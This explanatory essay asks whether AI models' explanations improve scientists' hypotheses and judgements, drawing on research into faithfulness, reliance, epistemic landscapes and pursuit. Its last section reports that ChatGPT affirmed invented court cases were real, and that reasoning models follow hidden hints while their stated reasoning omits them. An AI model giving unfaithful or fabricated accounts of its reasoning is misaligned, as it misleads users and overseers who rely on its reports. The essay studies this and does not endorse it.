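# Do explanations from AI models improve scientists' hypotheses and judgements?

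## What a model's explanation is, and how its effect on a scientist is measured

Scientists use machine-learning models, programs that learn patterns from data, to predict how a molecule will behave, how a turbulent flow will develop or whether a patient has a disease. The most accurate models are often neural networks, whose internal numbers people cannot interpret, so a field called explainable AI has developed to provide explanations with the outputs. An explanation is anything that a model, or an analysis of a model, offers as the reason for an output. An output without an explanation is a bare recommendation. The question is whether scientists who see the explanation form better hypotheses and make better judgements than scientists who see only the output.

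Suppose a chemist wants a compound that dissolves well in water. The chemist enters the structure of a candidate, and a neural network predicts poor solubility. The program also shows ten molecules that each differ from the candidate by a small edit and for which the network predicts a very different solubility. Several of the edits change the same part of the molecule. The chemist concludes that this part keeps the compound from dissolving, and plans to make a variant without it. Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich (2025), in *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification*, generate explanations this way. Their program lists every chemically valid small edit (adding, deleting or swapping an atom or bond), runs the network on each resulting molecule, and keeps the ten whose predictions change most.

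Given only the prediction, the chemist would probably have dropped the candidate. The explanation led the chemist to a hypothesis about the cause and to an experiment. Both may be mistaken, because the network may be wrong about molecules that nobody has made.

### Kinds of explanation

Six kinds come up repeatedly.

- A feature attribution is a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Engineers have scored the structures in a turbulent flow this way and used the most important ones to guide a learning controller, an example from Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*.
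- A counterfactual has the form "the answer would change if". *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) includes the case of a model that detects benzene rings, which are rings of six carbon atoms: swap one ring carbon for nitrogen, and the answer flips to no.
- A short equation condenses a pattern into a formula. Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Symbolic Model for Space Physics*, used a model to improve a formula for solar activity that NASA had proposed in 1993.
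- An extracted concept is a quantity inside the model that a person can name. Vinuesa and colleagues illustrate it with a network that squeezes video of a swinging pendulum into two numbers, the pendulum's angle and the rate at which the angle changes.
- A rationale gives the reason in ordinary language, and a language model usually writes it. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had GPT-4o predict whether a student would pass a course and add a brief reason.
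- A proof is a chain of steps from accepted premises to the conclusion. A model asked whether there are infinitely many primes might add Euclid's argument: multiply the primes on any finite list, add one, and the result has a prime factor missing from the list.

Proofs, equations and feature attributions differ in how a reader can check them. A mathematician can go through a proof line by line without knowing anything about the model that produced it, and a physicist can test an equation on new measurements. Feature attribution scores, however, describe the model, so measuring a turbulent flow can't show whether they are right.

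### The model and the world

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) separates two purposes for analysing a model. An auditor wants to know how the model behaves, perhaps to find faults or to check it against legal norms, and approaches it with suspicion. A scientist wants to learn about the phenomenon that the model predicts, and has to trust the model to some extent to do so.

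In their example, a researcher named Laura studies how students' language skills relate to their mathematics. Laura first fits a straight line to predict mathematics grades from Portuguese grades, using records from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. The slope is 0.77, which means that students who score one point higher in Portuguese score on average about three-quarters of a point higher in mathematics. If a straight line suits the data, the slope describes both the students and the model. Laura then trains a neural network on all the available attributes, and the mean squared error on unseen students falls from 16.0 to 8.9. But no single weight in the network corresponds to anything about students, so to learn about them Laura averages the network's predictions over students who share a Portuguese grade. The resulting curve is trustworthy for Portuguese grades between 8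 and 17, because outside that range there are too few data. Even within that range, the curve shows an association and does not establish that extra Portuguese lessons would raise anyone's mathematics grade.

Equations derived from a model also need careful interpretation. In *A universal equation to predict $\Omega_{\rm m}$ from halo and galaxy catalogues* (2023), cosmologists trained a network to estimate how much matter the universe contains, then searched for short formulas that approximate the relations the network had learned. Such a formula describes the network, and it describes the universe only if the relations the network learned are true of the universe.

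For the chemist's case, Teufel and colleagues define this gap between model and world precisely. They call a counterfactual truthful if the intervals for the original and edited molecules do not overlap. Each interval is centred on the molecule's true value and extends in both directions by the network's error, which is the distance between the predicted and true values. In an invented example, the original molecule has a true value of 2.5 and a prediction of 2.0, so its interval is 2.0 to 3.0. If the edited molecule has a true value of 4.5 and a prediction of 5.0, its interval is 4.0 to 5.0, and the counterfactual is truthful. If the edited molecule's true value is instead 3.0, its interval is 1.0 to 5.0, which covers the original one. The counterfactual is then not truthful, and the chemist has learned nothing reliable about solubility from the change in the network's prediction.

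The check requires the true value for the edited molecule, which usually takes an experiment to find. Teufel and colleagues instead estimate the network's uncertainty and discard the counterfactuals for which it is high.

A mechanism has to meet a higher standard than a predictive pattern. By the criteria in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), it should lead to observations beyond the ones that suggested it, explain why the regularity occurs and identify where it fails. Dale, Kazeev and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI4X Roadmap* that explanations can create false knowledge if they have no causal grounding or change from one method to the next.

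### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates the difference with a text generator trained on explanations written by people. The generator learns to produce reasons that people accept, but nothing guarantees that those reasons match the computation behind the answer. The paper also describes a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reason. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation.

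*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that plausibility is also independent of whether the model was correct. An explanation can be faithful and still false about the world. The chemist's ten counterfactuals match the network's predictions exactly, because the program obtained them by running the network, but all ten predictions may be wrong. Conversely, a language model may give a correct textbook mechanism that played no part in its answer. An auditor should reject that explanation, though a scientist looking for a hypothesis might find it useful.

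Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people how convincing an explanation is, or by comparing a model's highlights with human annotators' highlights. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Researchers who have tested convincing explanations have often found them unfaithful.

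### What a study can measure

Few papers on explainable AI test explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, but could identify only 128 (0.7 per cent) that included a human study. Their keyword search must have missed some, but even if there were ten times as many, the share would be only 7 per cent. Many of the human studies only asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

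Such opinions are a poor guide to an explanation's effect. Participants in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) rated their own understanding and trust higher when a language model's text accompanied a visualisation of an AI decision, but these ratings don't measure whether they understood more. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users welcomed the explanations, but there was no significant change in how often they accepted the AI's recommendations or how confident they felt. Eye tracking suggested that they read the explanation instead of checking the shift plan.

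Five other outcomes are closer to what matters in science. The simplest is accuracy, the share of cases the expert gets right in their final answer.

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. An expert who is 90 per cent sure of each of 100 answers, and gets 70 right, is badly calibrated. Steyvers and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, report that longer explanations raised users' confidence in a language model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. A study has to ask people for their probability estimates as well as their decisions, because an explanation can change an estimate without changing the decision. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, describe a physician deciding on a biopsy, with a payoff of 1 if the biopsy finds disease,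 0 if it finds none, and a fixed value in between for not doing one. If that value is 0.5, the physician should do the biopsy whenever disease is more likely than not, so an explanation that raises the physician's estimate from 60 to 90 per cent does not change the decision.

Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and explain that a correct final answer doesn't show how an expert uses advice if the expert already had that answer and the model agreed. In 20 of the 22, experimenters therefore asked participants for an answer, showed them the advice, and let them change their answer. They could then count how often people who began wrong switched to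 correct advice, and how often people who began right rejected wrong advice. However, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, note that making people commit to an answer before they see the advice reduces overreliance, so the procedure affects the behaviour it is used to measure.

A new hypothesis can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers can instead ask other experts to rate it, run the experiment it suggests, or test whether it helps someone predict results. *Predictive Credit* (2026) uses the last method and values an explanation by how much it improves forecasts of experimental outcomes.

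The remaining outcome is the skill that people keep once they no longer have the model. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes this as sound judgement of new claims, months later and without the assistant, and recounts a randomised experiment in high-school mathematics that shows why it should be tested separately. Students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam than students who had practised without one, while a version that gave hints largely avoided this loss. In the experiments reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), a session of 10 to 15 minutes with the AI was enough to lower people's performance once they lost access to it. The content of an explanation can also affect how much people learn. In a study with 628 participants, Buçinca and colleagues tested explanations that contrasted the AI's choice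 with the one a person would probably have made. People learned more from these than from explanations that only justified the AI's choice, and were no less accurate while they had the help.

### Three conditions

To find out what an explanation adds, an experimenter needs to observe experts working alone, with only a recommendation, and with both a recommendation and its explanation. Comparing only the first and last groups measures the combined effect of the recommendation and explanation, and a good recommendation could account for all of the gain. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem throughout the earlier literature. In one task, people alone spotted deceptive hotel reviews with 51 per cent accuracy, and people with an AI that explained itself reached 75 per cent. The AI alone scored 87 per cent, so participants could have improved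 simply by following it more often.

Leaving out the unaided experts can cause a different error. If unexplained advice misleads people and the explanation undoes half the damage, comparing the two advised groups would show only the improvement, and researchers would miss that everyone would have done best with no AI. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues urged researchers to report their control conditions in full. An early experiment with all three conditions, in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), had 18 people without AI, 19 with unexplained advice and 65 with explanations.

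Theory offers a reason to expect little from the last step. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation has no value to an ideal reasoner who already has the model's inputs and prediction. A program computes the explanation from the inputs and prediction, so the explanation cannot add information about the case. The ideal reasoner also knows exactly how inputs relate to true answers, which no scientist does. Any benefit must therefore come from helping people make better use of information they already have, and only an experiment on people can measure that.

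A scientist's accuracy can stay the same while their use of a model's advice gets worse. For example, a model might advise on 100 cases and be right in 80. Each case has two possible answers, so a scientist who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one.

| | Bare recommendation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, expert follows | 72 | 78 |
| Model right, expert rejects (underreliance) | 8 | 2 |
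| Model wrong, expert rejects | 8 | 2 |
| Model wrong, expert follows (overreliance) | 12 | 18 |
| Expert's correct answers | 80 | 80 |

The expert scores 80 either way, the same as the model alone. But overreliance rises from 12 cases to 18, so the share of the model's errors that the expert catches falls from 40 per cent to 10 per cent.

The tie depends on how often the model is right. If the expert kept the same habits with a model that was right in only 60 cases, the score would be 70 with bare recommendations and 62.5 with explanations. With a model right in 90 cases, the score would be higher with explanations, at about 89 compared with 85. This should worry scientists in particular, because they often want help at the edge of what is known, where nobody can say how often the model is right.

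Marusich and colleagues found this pattern in a real study, where accuracy stayed roughly flat while people followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. A combined score for appropriate reliance can also mislead. In two comparisons in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised this score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points, but there was no sign that participants had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

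### The kinds of evidence

Theoretical models that treat research as a search can show how an explanation might help a scientist, but not whether it does. Experiments that teach people strategies found by machines can measure what those people retain. Comparisons with and without explanations isolate the explanation's effect, but seldom on experts: 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers. Trials with physicians and a randomised trial of data analysts test professionals, but on narrower tasks than open-ended research. Scientists' ratings of machine-made hypotheses record what experts find promising, and forecasting tests check whether an explanation helps to predict results. Case reports come closest to discovery, since they describe scientists who learned something by studying a model's output. However, they rarely include a comparison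 with a colleague who saw only the prediction, and few people write up explanations that led nowhere.

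## How explanations might help scientists leave a good idea for a better one

Scientists often improve a method or theory through small changes, keeping those that help. This can leave them with an idea that is better than any similar idea but much worse than some very different one. A cognitive valley is the stretch of worse-looking ideas between the two. One argument for attaching explanations to a model's output is that they could give a scientist a reason to cross such a valley when a recommendation alone would not.

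Suppose that a problem has seven possible approaches, each a small modification of the one before.

| Approach | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

A researcher who starts at A and accepts only improvements moves to B, tries C, finds it worse and goes back. The researcher then stays at B, worth 5, and never crosses the valley (C, D and E) to reach G, worth 9. The researcher can't tell from these results whether B is the best approach, because the best approach would also have worse neighbours. Experimenters have built a task in which the best strategy begins with losses, to test whether people can learn that strategy from a machine.

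### Research as a search over a landscape

Philosophers of science study this kind of search with computer simulations. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) represent a research topic, about as broad as the subject of a specialised conference, as an epistemic landscape. Each point on the landscape is an approach, which combines a research question, techniques for gathering data, methods for analysing them and background theories for interpreting them. The height of the point is the significance of the truths that the approach would yield. They measure significance because truths are easy to find and many of them, such as many null results in a laboratory, are of little interest.

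The simulated scientists start at random places on flat ground of no significance, and they can't see the landscape ahead. The simplest ones are hill climbers. A climber steps forward and keeps going if the new patch is higher. If the patch is lower, the climber steps back and picks a random direction. On level ground, the climber has a 2 per cent chance of trying a new direction. A climber who reaches the top of any hill stays there, because every step away leads down and the climber reverses it.

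Weisberg and Muldoon compared these climbers with followers, who favour approaches that others have already taken, and mavericks, who avoid them. Mavericks did far better than the other two groups, and adding them to a population of followers made the followers more productive. The simulations seemed to show that a community needs some members who are willing to try approaches nobody has taken.

In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found programming errors in two of the three strategies. Under the published rule, a climber crosses flat ground in a nearly straight line, but in the program the climber stood still 98 per cent of the time. They also tried two simpler strategies, with ten searchers in each run, on the same landscape, a grid of 101 by 101 patches with two hills.

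| Strategy | Runs that found both peaks | Mean steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing, as Weisberg and Muldoon ran it | 95% | 6,075 |
| Straight line, ignoring height | 99.8% | 1,855 |
| Random steps on flat ground, uphill on hills | 98.9% | 249 |

Searchers who ignored significance found the peaks three times as fast as the original climbers. Much of the mavericks' advantage therefore came from being compared with slow searchers. When Alexander and colleagues tested rugged landscapes with many hills, learning from others helped only in particular circumstances, and scientists may be unable to tell whether those circumstances apply to them.

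This dispute is about how a community should divide up its search, and it does not address the single researcher's problem at B. In these simulations, a scientist learns the height of a patch only by going there or by watching someone who has. An explanation could give a scientist information about an approach nobody has tried, but neither model includes that kind of information.

### Why the ground between two good ideas is poor

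Moving from a good idea to a better one can require passing through worse ones when the value of one choice depends on another. For example, a chemist's catalyst may work well in the usual solvent. A new catalyst in a new solvent would double the yield, but changing only the catalyst or only the solvent would make the reaction fail. A chemist who changes one thing at a time and keeps only the changes that help will never find the better pair.

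In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin use a standard model of such problems called an NK landscape. N is the number of choices a research team has to make, and K is the number of other choices that affect the value of each one. If K is zero, the team can settle every choice separately and never has to accept a worse combination on the way to a better one. As K rises, local improvements become a less reliable guide to the best combination.

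Habit can also keep researchers from leaving an idea. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes cognitive fixation, in which experience makes some ideas easy to think of and others very hard. People miss new uses for familiar things, or keep pursuing an increasingly narrow line of solutions. Experts often fail to produce ideas that depart from their expertise, while an informed outsider might see the problem afresh. Some of the most novel product ideas come from users with needs so extreme that no existing product meets them.

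Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, applies the same picture to science as a whole, turned upside down. Each scientific framework has a cost, made up of the phenomena it can't explain, the difficulty of calculating with it and the degree to which it obscures what is going on. Science moves towards lower cost by small steps and settles in a "local minimum trap", where no small change helps although a very different framework would cost less. Three mechanisms hold it there:

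- Cognitive lock-in comes from the way people think. Physicists, for example, prefer linear approximations and pictures in space.
- Formal lock-in comes from mathematical tools and notation. Calculus suits smooth change, so scientists force discrete or random processes into continuous form.
- Institutional lock-in comes from training, peer review, grants and prizes, all of which favour work inside the existing framework.

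Mabrok thinks the same effort could almost certainly have produced better science than we have now. This is hard to test, because nobody can evaluate a framework that nobody has developed. The lock-in mechanisms are easier to accept than this claim about all of science. They also make switching hard even for a researcher who knows which idea to pursue, because reviewers and funders will judge the new work while it still looks worse than what it is meant to replace.

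### The price of a crossing

For the researcher at B, reaching G would add 4. Suppose that if G is not as good as hoped, the wasted work on C, D and E is a loss of 3 in the same units, one for each. If p is the probability that G is as good as hoped, the expected gain from crossing is 4p − 3(1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43. A researcher who has seen G recommended without an explanation and puts p at 0.30 should stay at B, because crossing would lose 0.9 on average.

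Suppose the model also explains its recommendation. The effect should depend on how often such explanations convince the researcher when the idea is true, compared with when it is false. Of 100 ideas recommended this way, 30 are true. If the explanation is convincing for 24 of the 30 true ideas and 28 of the 70 false ones, it is twice as likely to convince when the idea is true. Of the 52 ideas with convincing explanations, 24 are true, so a convincing explanation raises the probability that the idea is true from 0.30 to 0.46. Crossing is now worthwhile, but the average gain is only about 0.23.

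If the explanation is convincing for 60 per cent of both true and false ideas, 18 of every 60 convincing explanations belong to true ideas, and the probability that the idea is true stays at 0.30. It would also stay at 0.30 if every explanation were convincing. A researcher who crossed because the explanation was convincing would still lose 0.9 on average. With these numbers, a convincing explanation justifies crossing only if explanations are convincing at least 1.75 times as often for true ideas as for false ones.

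### Pursuing an idea without believing it

At a probability of 0.46 the researcher still thinks that G is more likely to fail than to succeed. Crossing is reasonable anyway, because it takes less evidence to justify working on an idea than to justify believing it. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, build an account of machine-learning models in science on this distinction. They define the worth of pursuing a hypothesis H as

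$$P(H) = \text{expected epistemic value} - \text{expected practical cost}.$$

The expected epistemic value is the average value of three possible endings, weighted by how likely each is if the scientist pursues the hypothesis: the scientist accepts it, rejects it or remains undecided. The practical cost is the time, labour and money involved, averaged in the same way. Rejection can also be valuable, which the calculation for G left out. If learning that G fails were worth 1, perhaps because others could then avoid it, the net loss from failure would fall from 3 to 2, and crossing would be worthwhile at any probability above 1/3.

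On this account, a model can give scientists reason to pursue an idea without explaining anything. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues take most of their examples from AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A biologist has reason to follow up a predicted structure if it fits what biologists know about how proteins fold, if it suggests a mechanism or an experiment, or simply if it saves time. Determining a structure by experiment or simulation can take weeks or months, while AlphaFold takes seconds.

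A research programme's priorities can change when some hypotheses start to take fewer resources to pursue. In one illustration, a scientist has 100 hypotheses that would each take the same resources to pursue, and the first is the most valuable. If a new method means the other 99 take very few resources, it may be reasonable to work on those instead, although each is worth less on its own.

This is a serious argument for accepting recommendations without explanations. The philosopher Eamon Duede goes further, arguing that a model's accuracy on data held back from its training is enough to guide which ideas scientists pursue. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues think this is only part of the answer. The model may have learned shortcuts that worked on the test data but fail elsewhere, or the new cases may differ from the tested ones. An idea on the far side of a valley is likely to be a new kind of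 case. The model's track record is a poor guide there, so a scientist needs an explanation more than when the model predicts the structure of another ordinary protein.

Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Lorentz's and Einstein's theories at first explained the known data about equally well, but that Einstein's proved far more fruitful and led to the equivalence of mass and energy. Physicists initially had to choose between the theories on their promise, and they could work out what would follow if the speed of light really were constant. Scientists can draw consequences from an explanation in the same way, but a list of accurate predictions gives them much less to work with.

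Scientists can recognise a promising idea more easily in hindsight. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which scientists overrate a model's ideas because the model is quick and easy to use. The term echoes Messeri and Crockett's (2024) *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, which describes how scientists can believe they understand more than they do.

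### What an explanation could supply

When a researcher is deciding whether to leave an idea for a distant one, an explanation could change the probability that the distant idea is good, the resources needed to find out, and the value of the current idea.

To persuade scientists that a very different idea is more likely to be better than their own, an explanation has to give them a reason to expect it. The information scientist Don Swanson found such a reason for treating Raynaud's disorder with fish oil. *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (Sourati and Evans, 2021) retells the case. One body of research linked Raynaud's disorder to the viscosity of blood, and a separate one showed that fish oil lowers that viscosity. Hardly anyone worked in both fields and could connect the two findings. Later experiments supported the hypothesis. If a program had recommended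 fish oil without giving a reason, a physician could have judged the recommendation by little except the program's record. Given the link through viscosity, the physician could check each half of the argument in its own literature before treating anyone.

The loss from a failed attempt depends on what the researcher knows about the intermediate steps. A researcher who has only a recommendation of G and gets a poor result at C can't tell whether that result is a normal stage on the way or a sign that the recommendation was wrong. Suppose instead that an explanation predicts an observation at C that would not occur if the idea were false. The researcher can then look for it and turn back after one step if it is missing. This reduces the loss from failure from 3 to 1 and lowers the threshold to 1/5, so crossing is worthwhile even at the original probability of 0.30.

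An explanation can also offer steps that start from something familiar. Cornuéjols, Tiberghien and Collet (2017), in *Tunnel effects in cognition*, studied pairs of high-school students who were asked to describe a battery lighting a bulb as a chain of energy transfers, using concepts they had just learned about. A correct chain runs from the battery to the bulb and on to the surroundings. Six of the seven pairs first drew something like an electrical circuit, with energy following the current through both wires. Nearly all the students then began to reason about this drawing in terms of energy and look for a better one. Cornuéjols and colleagues call this a tunnel effect because the students carried a whole model from one subject into another without taking it apart and rebuilding it.

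This suggests that a scientist might reach an unfamiliar idea more easily through an explanation in familiar terms, even an imperfect one. But the drawing was wrong, and students who had stopped there would have had only an account of electricity with new labels. The study also had seven pairs and no comparison group, so it can't show that going through the wrong drawing helped them.

Finally, an explanation could show that the present idea is only locally best. Mabrok's main example is the theory of lift that Martin Kutta published in 1910 and that aeronautical engineers learn. It applies only to steady flow around wings with a single sharp trailing edge, which excludes the flight of insects. Haithem Taha and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, used a nineteenth-century principle of mechanics to derive a theory in which Kutta's condition is a special case. Taha spent years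 studying the history and philosophy of mechanics before the idea came, and published nothing from that work during those years.

This work did not involve AI, but Mabrok proposes that AI systems could gather the failures of an accepted framework and look for what they have in common. If such an analysis showed that B was really worth 3, the gain from reaching G would rise from 4 to 6 and the threshold would fall from 0.43 to 0.33. That is still above 0.30, so knowing that B is flawed would not be enough to justify crossing to G. The researcher would also need some reason to think that G is better.

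### Ideas that nobody is placed to think of

All of this assumes that a model can find a good idea that scientists can reach only by way of worse ones. But AI systems learn from what scientists have written, and scientists wrote it from within the frameworks they would need to leave. Mabrok calls this the bootstrap paradox. One reply is that the literature also records abandoned theories and unexplained failures. Another is that an AI system has no career to protect and no years of training in one formalism to give up. Mabrok also sees a risk that AI will entrench existing frameworks, because most AI for science speeds up work within them, which makes them more productive and gives scientists less reason to leave.

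Sourati and Evans have measured how cognitively available an idea is, meaning how likely researchers' past work and contacts are to lead them to it. In the 2021 study they built a network connecting authors, materials and properties that appear in the same papers. A simulated walker starts at a property such as ferroelectricity, moves to a paper that mentions it, then to an author or material in that paper, then to another paper, and so on. A material that the walker often reaches counts as cognitively available to the scientists who study the property.

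The method was good at predicting what scientists would try next. Its predictions of which materials researchers would next link to an energy-related property were about twice as precise as predictions from the text of papers alone. For COVID-19, 36 to 38 per cent of the treatments it picked entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10 per cent for the text-based method. A treatment that entered a trial counted as a correct prediction whether or not it worked.

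*Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery* (Sourati and Evans, 2022) then used the measure to look for hypotheses far from the experts. Its program gives each hypothesis one score for plausibility, based on the language of published papers, and another for distance from the experts. A setting between −1 and 1 controls how the scores are combined. At negative values the program picks hypotheses close to the experts, at zero it ignores distance, and at positive values it picks hypotheses far from them. As the setting rose, fewer of the hypotheses appeared in later papers, and for most properties those that did took longer to appear.

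Most of the hypotheses that few scientists were likely to consider had never been studied, so Sourati and Evans judged them by physical calculations or by data on how proteins interact. Average scores held up until the setting reached nearly 0.4, although the overlap with published discoveries had fallen much earlier. Settings from 0.2 to 0.3 were the most consistently promising. This is evidence that good ideas lie where few scientists are likely to look. It is indirect because the scores were available for only about 45 per cent of the properties and rest on accepted theory, so they may be inaccurate for ideas that depart from it.

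In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) extended the approach from materials to research directions. They identified 273 recurring ideas in 16,068 papers on language models, then trained one model to judge whether a set of ideas fits together and another to judge whether any group of authors is well placed to combine them. To test the method, they trained the models on pre-2025 papers and ranked 1.14 million possible combinations of three ideas. The top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers, 36 times as many as expected by chance.

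Only 29 of the 762 were strictly new, meaning that no earlier paper contained all three ideas. Giving some weight to unavailability raised the number of strictly new ones to 40, compared with about 12 expected by chance, but reduced the total from 762 to 453. The test counts only ideas that somebody published within a year, so it misses the least available ones. In a small blind study, ten raters with postgraduate degrees gave the method's ideas the same average quality score (4.03) as those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Random combinations scored 3.75 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.68, which suggests that ten ratings per method were too few to rank the methods.

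The same experiments suggest that AI systems can get locked in too. By a standard measure of diversity, 300 ideas that Claude produced in separate requests amounted to about 57 distinct ones, compared with 225 for the method of Artiles and colleagues. When an automated research program developed ten of Claude's ideas, the number centred on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, grew from two to eight. Repeated refinement led the ideas back to a familiar peak, much as it does for the researcher at B.

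None of these studies gave the unavailable ideas to working scientists, with or without explanations. Scientists would probably find them hard to judge, because an idea is unavailable when few people know both of the fields it joins, and so few can tell from experience whether it is good. An explanation is therefore more useful for these ideas, but also harder to check.

### When a whole community takes the same advice

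An explanation that helps one scientist leave a good idea for a better one could still harm science if it leads every scientist to the same idea. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin simulated the effect of shared AI advice on 100 researchers who each make 20 yes-or-no decisions. The AI can advise on the ten computational decisions, such as which machine-learning model a drug-discovery team should use. The other ten concern matters such as trial design. In each round, a researcher copies a more successful colleague, tries a single change or asks the AI, and keeps the result only if it is an improvement.

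The researchers therefore never accept a temporary loss. They can still cross a valley, because copying a colleague or taking the AI's advice can change many decisions at once. In the simplest version, the AI gives everyone the ten computational choices of whichever researcher is doing best at the time.

Whether this helped depended on how separate the two halves of the problem were. Fazelpour and colleagues measure separateness as the share of each half's dependencies that stay within that half. At a share of 0.8 or more, low to moderate use of the AI left the community better off than a community without AI. At 0.7 or less, the advice brought negligible benefit at best, and heavy use did harm. When the halves are less separate, the best team's computational choices may work only with that team's trial design, so other teams that ask for them can waste a round.

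The effect of the uniform advice also changed over time. When the halves were fully separate, early gains exceeded 20 per cent. Communities in which each researcher could explore only five decisions alone often kept a small part of the gain to the end. When each researcher could explore 15, the early gain often turned into a loss, because everyone had settled on the same good-enough solution before anyone found a better one. Across all settings, the advice cut the diversity of approaches by about a quarter on average, and communities that had been searching well on their own could lose the most from this.

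Copying a researcher chosen at random from the top tenth, instead of always copying the best, helped only when the halves were largely separate. Personalised advice, in which the AI finds the one computational change that would most improve a particular researcher's strategy, did better. It raised performance across levels of separation, often without reducing diversity, but it could still lead researchers to the nearest local peak. A version that found the best pair of changes did better, as one would expect when each change alone can make things worse. The gains were also larger when researchers focused their own exploration on the decisions that the AI could not advise on.

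The simulated AI offers no explanations, and the simulated researchers don't need them because they know at once, and correctly, whether a change is an improvement. Bad advice therefore wastes only one round. Fazelpour and colleagues point out that real researchers may be unable to judge a suggestion in the areas where they most want help, and that the damage from a bad one may not show until much later. Those researchers have to decide based on the recommendation and any reasons given for it.

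## Why a convincing explanation can be wrong about the model or the world

A convincing explanation is a good reason to pursue a distant idea only if explanations of true ideas convince scientists more often than explanations of false ones. This can fail in three ways. Suppose a language model predicts that a compound will dissolve poorly and adds that a bulky ring keeps water away from it. The explanation is wrong about the model if the ring played no part in the prediction. The model is wrong about the world if the ring led to the prediction but makes no difference to the real compound. Or the chemist may feel that they now understand solubility, yet be unable to say what a smaller ring would do.

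### Reasons that did not produce the answer

When a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model runs again and generates text that fits the request. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that this text can't describe how the model reached the answer, because the model has no access to the parameters and internal activity that produced it. Asking for the answer and the explanation together doesn't change this. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process that users take them to describe, and thinks they deserve no more trust than any other output. For example, ChatGPT gave two New York lawyers court cases that did not exist. When they tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, it replied that the cases were real and that legal databases contained them.

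Sarkar's argument is about how language models work, while other researchers have tried to measure how faithfully a model's stated reasons reflect how it reached its answer. One common test gives the model a misleading hint, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. In the typical failure described in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), the model changes its answer to match the hint, but its written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

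Estimates of how faithfully models report their reasoning vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, revealed their use of a hint in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. It also cites Young, who tested 12 models and found faithfulness between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent, with the training method mattering more than the model's size. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers tested faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If the answer stays the same despite an inserted mistake, the model probably wasn't relying on that part of the reasoning.

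Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because better models fall for fewer hints. They ask instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains the decision. A second model then guesses what the first will decide about another patient who differs in one or two details. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If A is the share of correct guesses, the score is

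$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

For example, if the second model guesses 80 per cent of cases correctly without explanations and 86 per cent with them, the explanations have reduced its errors by 30 per cent, from 20 per cent of cases to 14 per cent.

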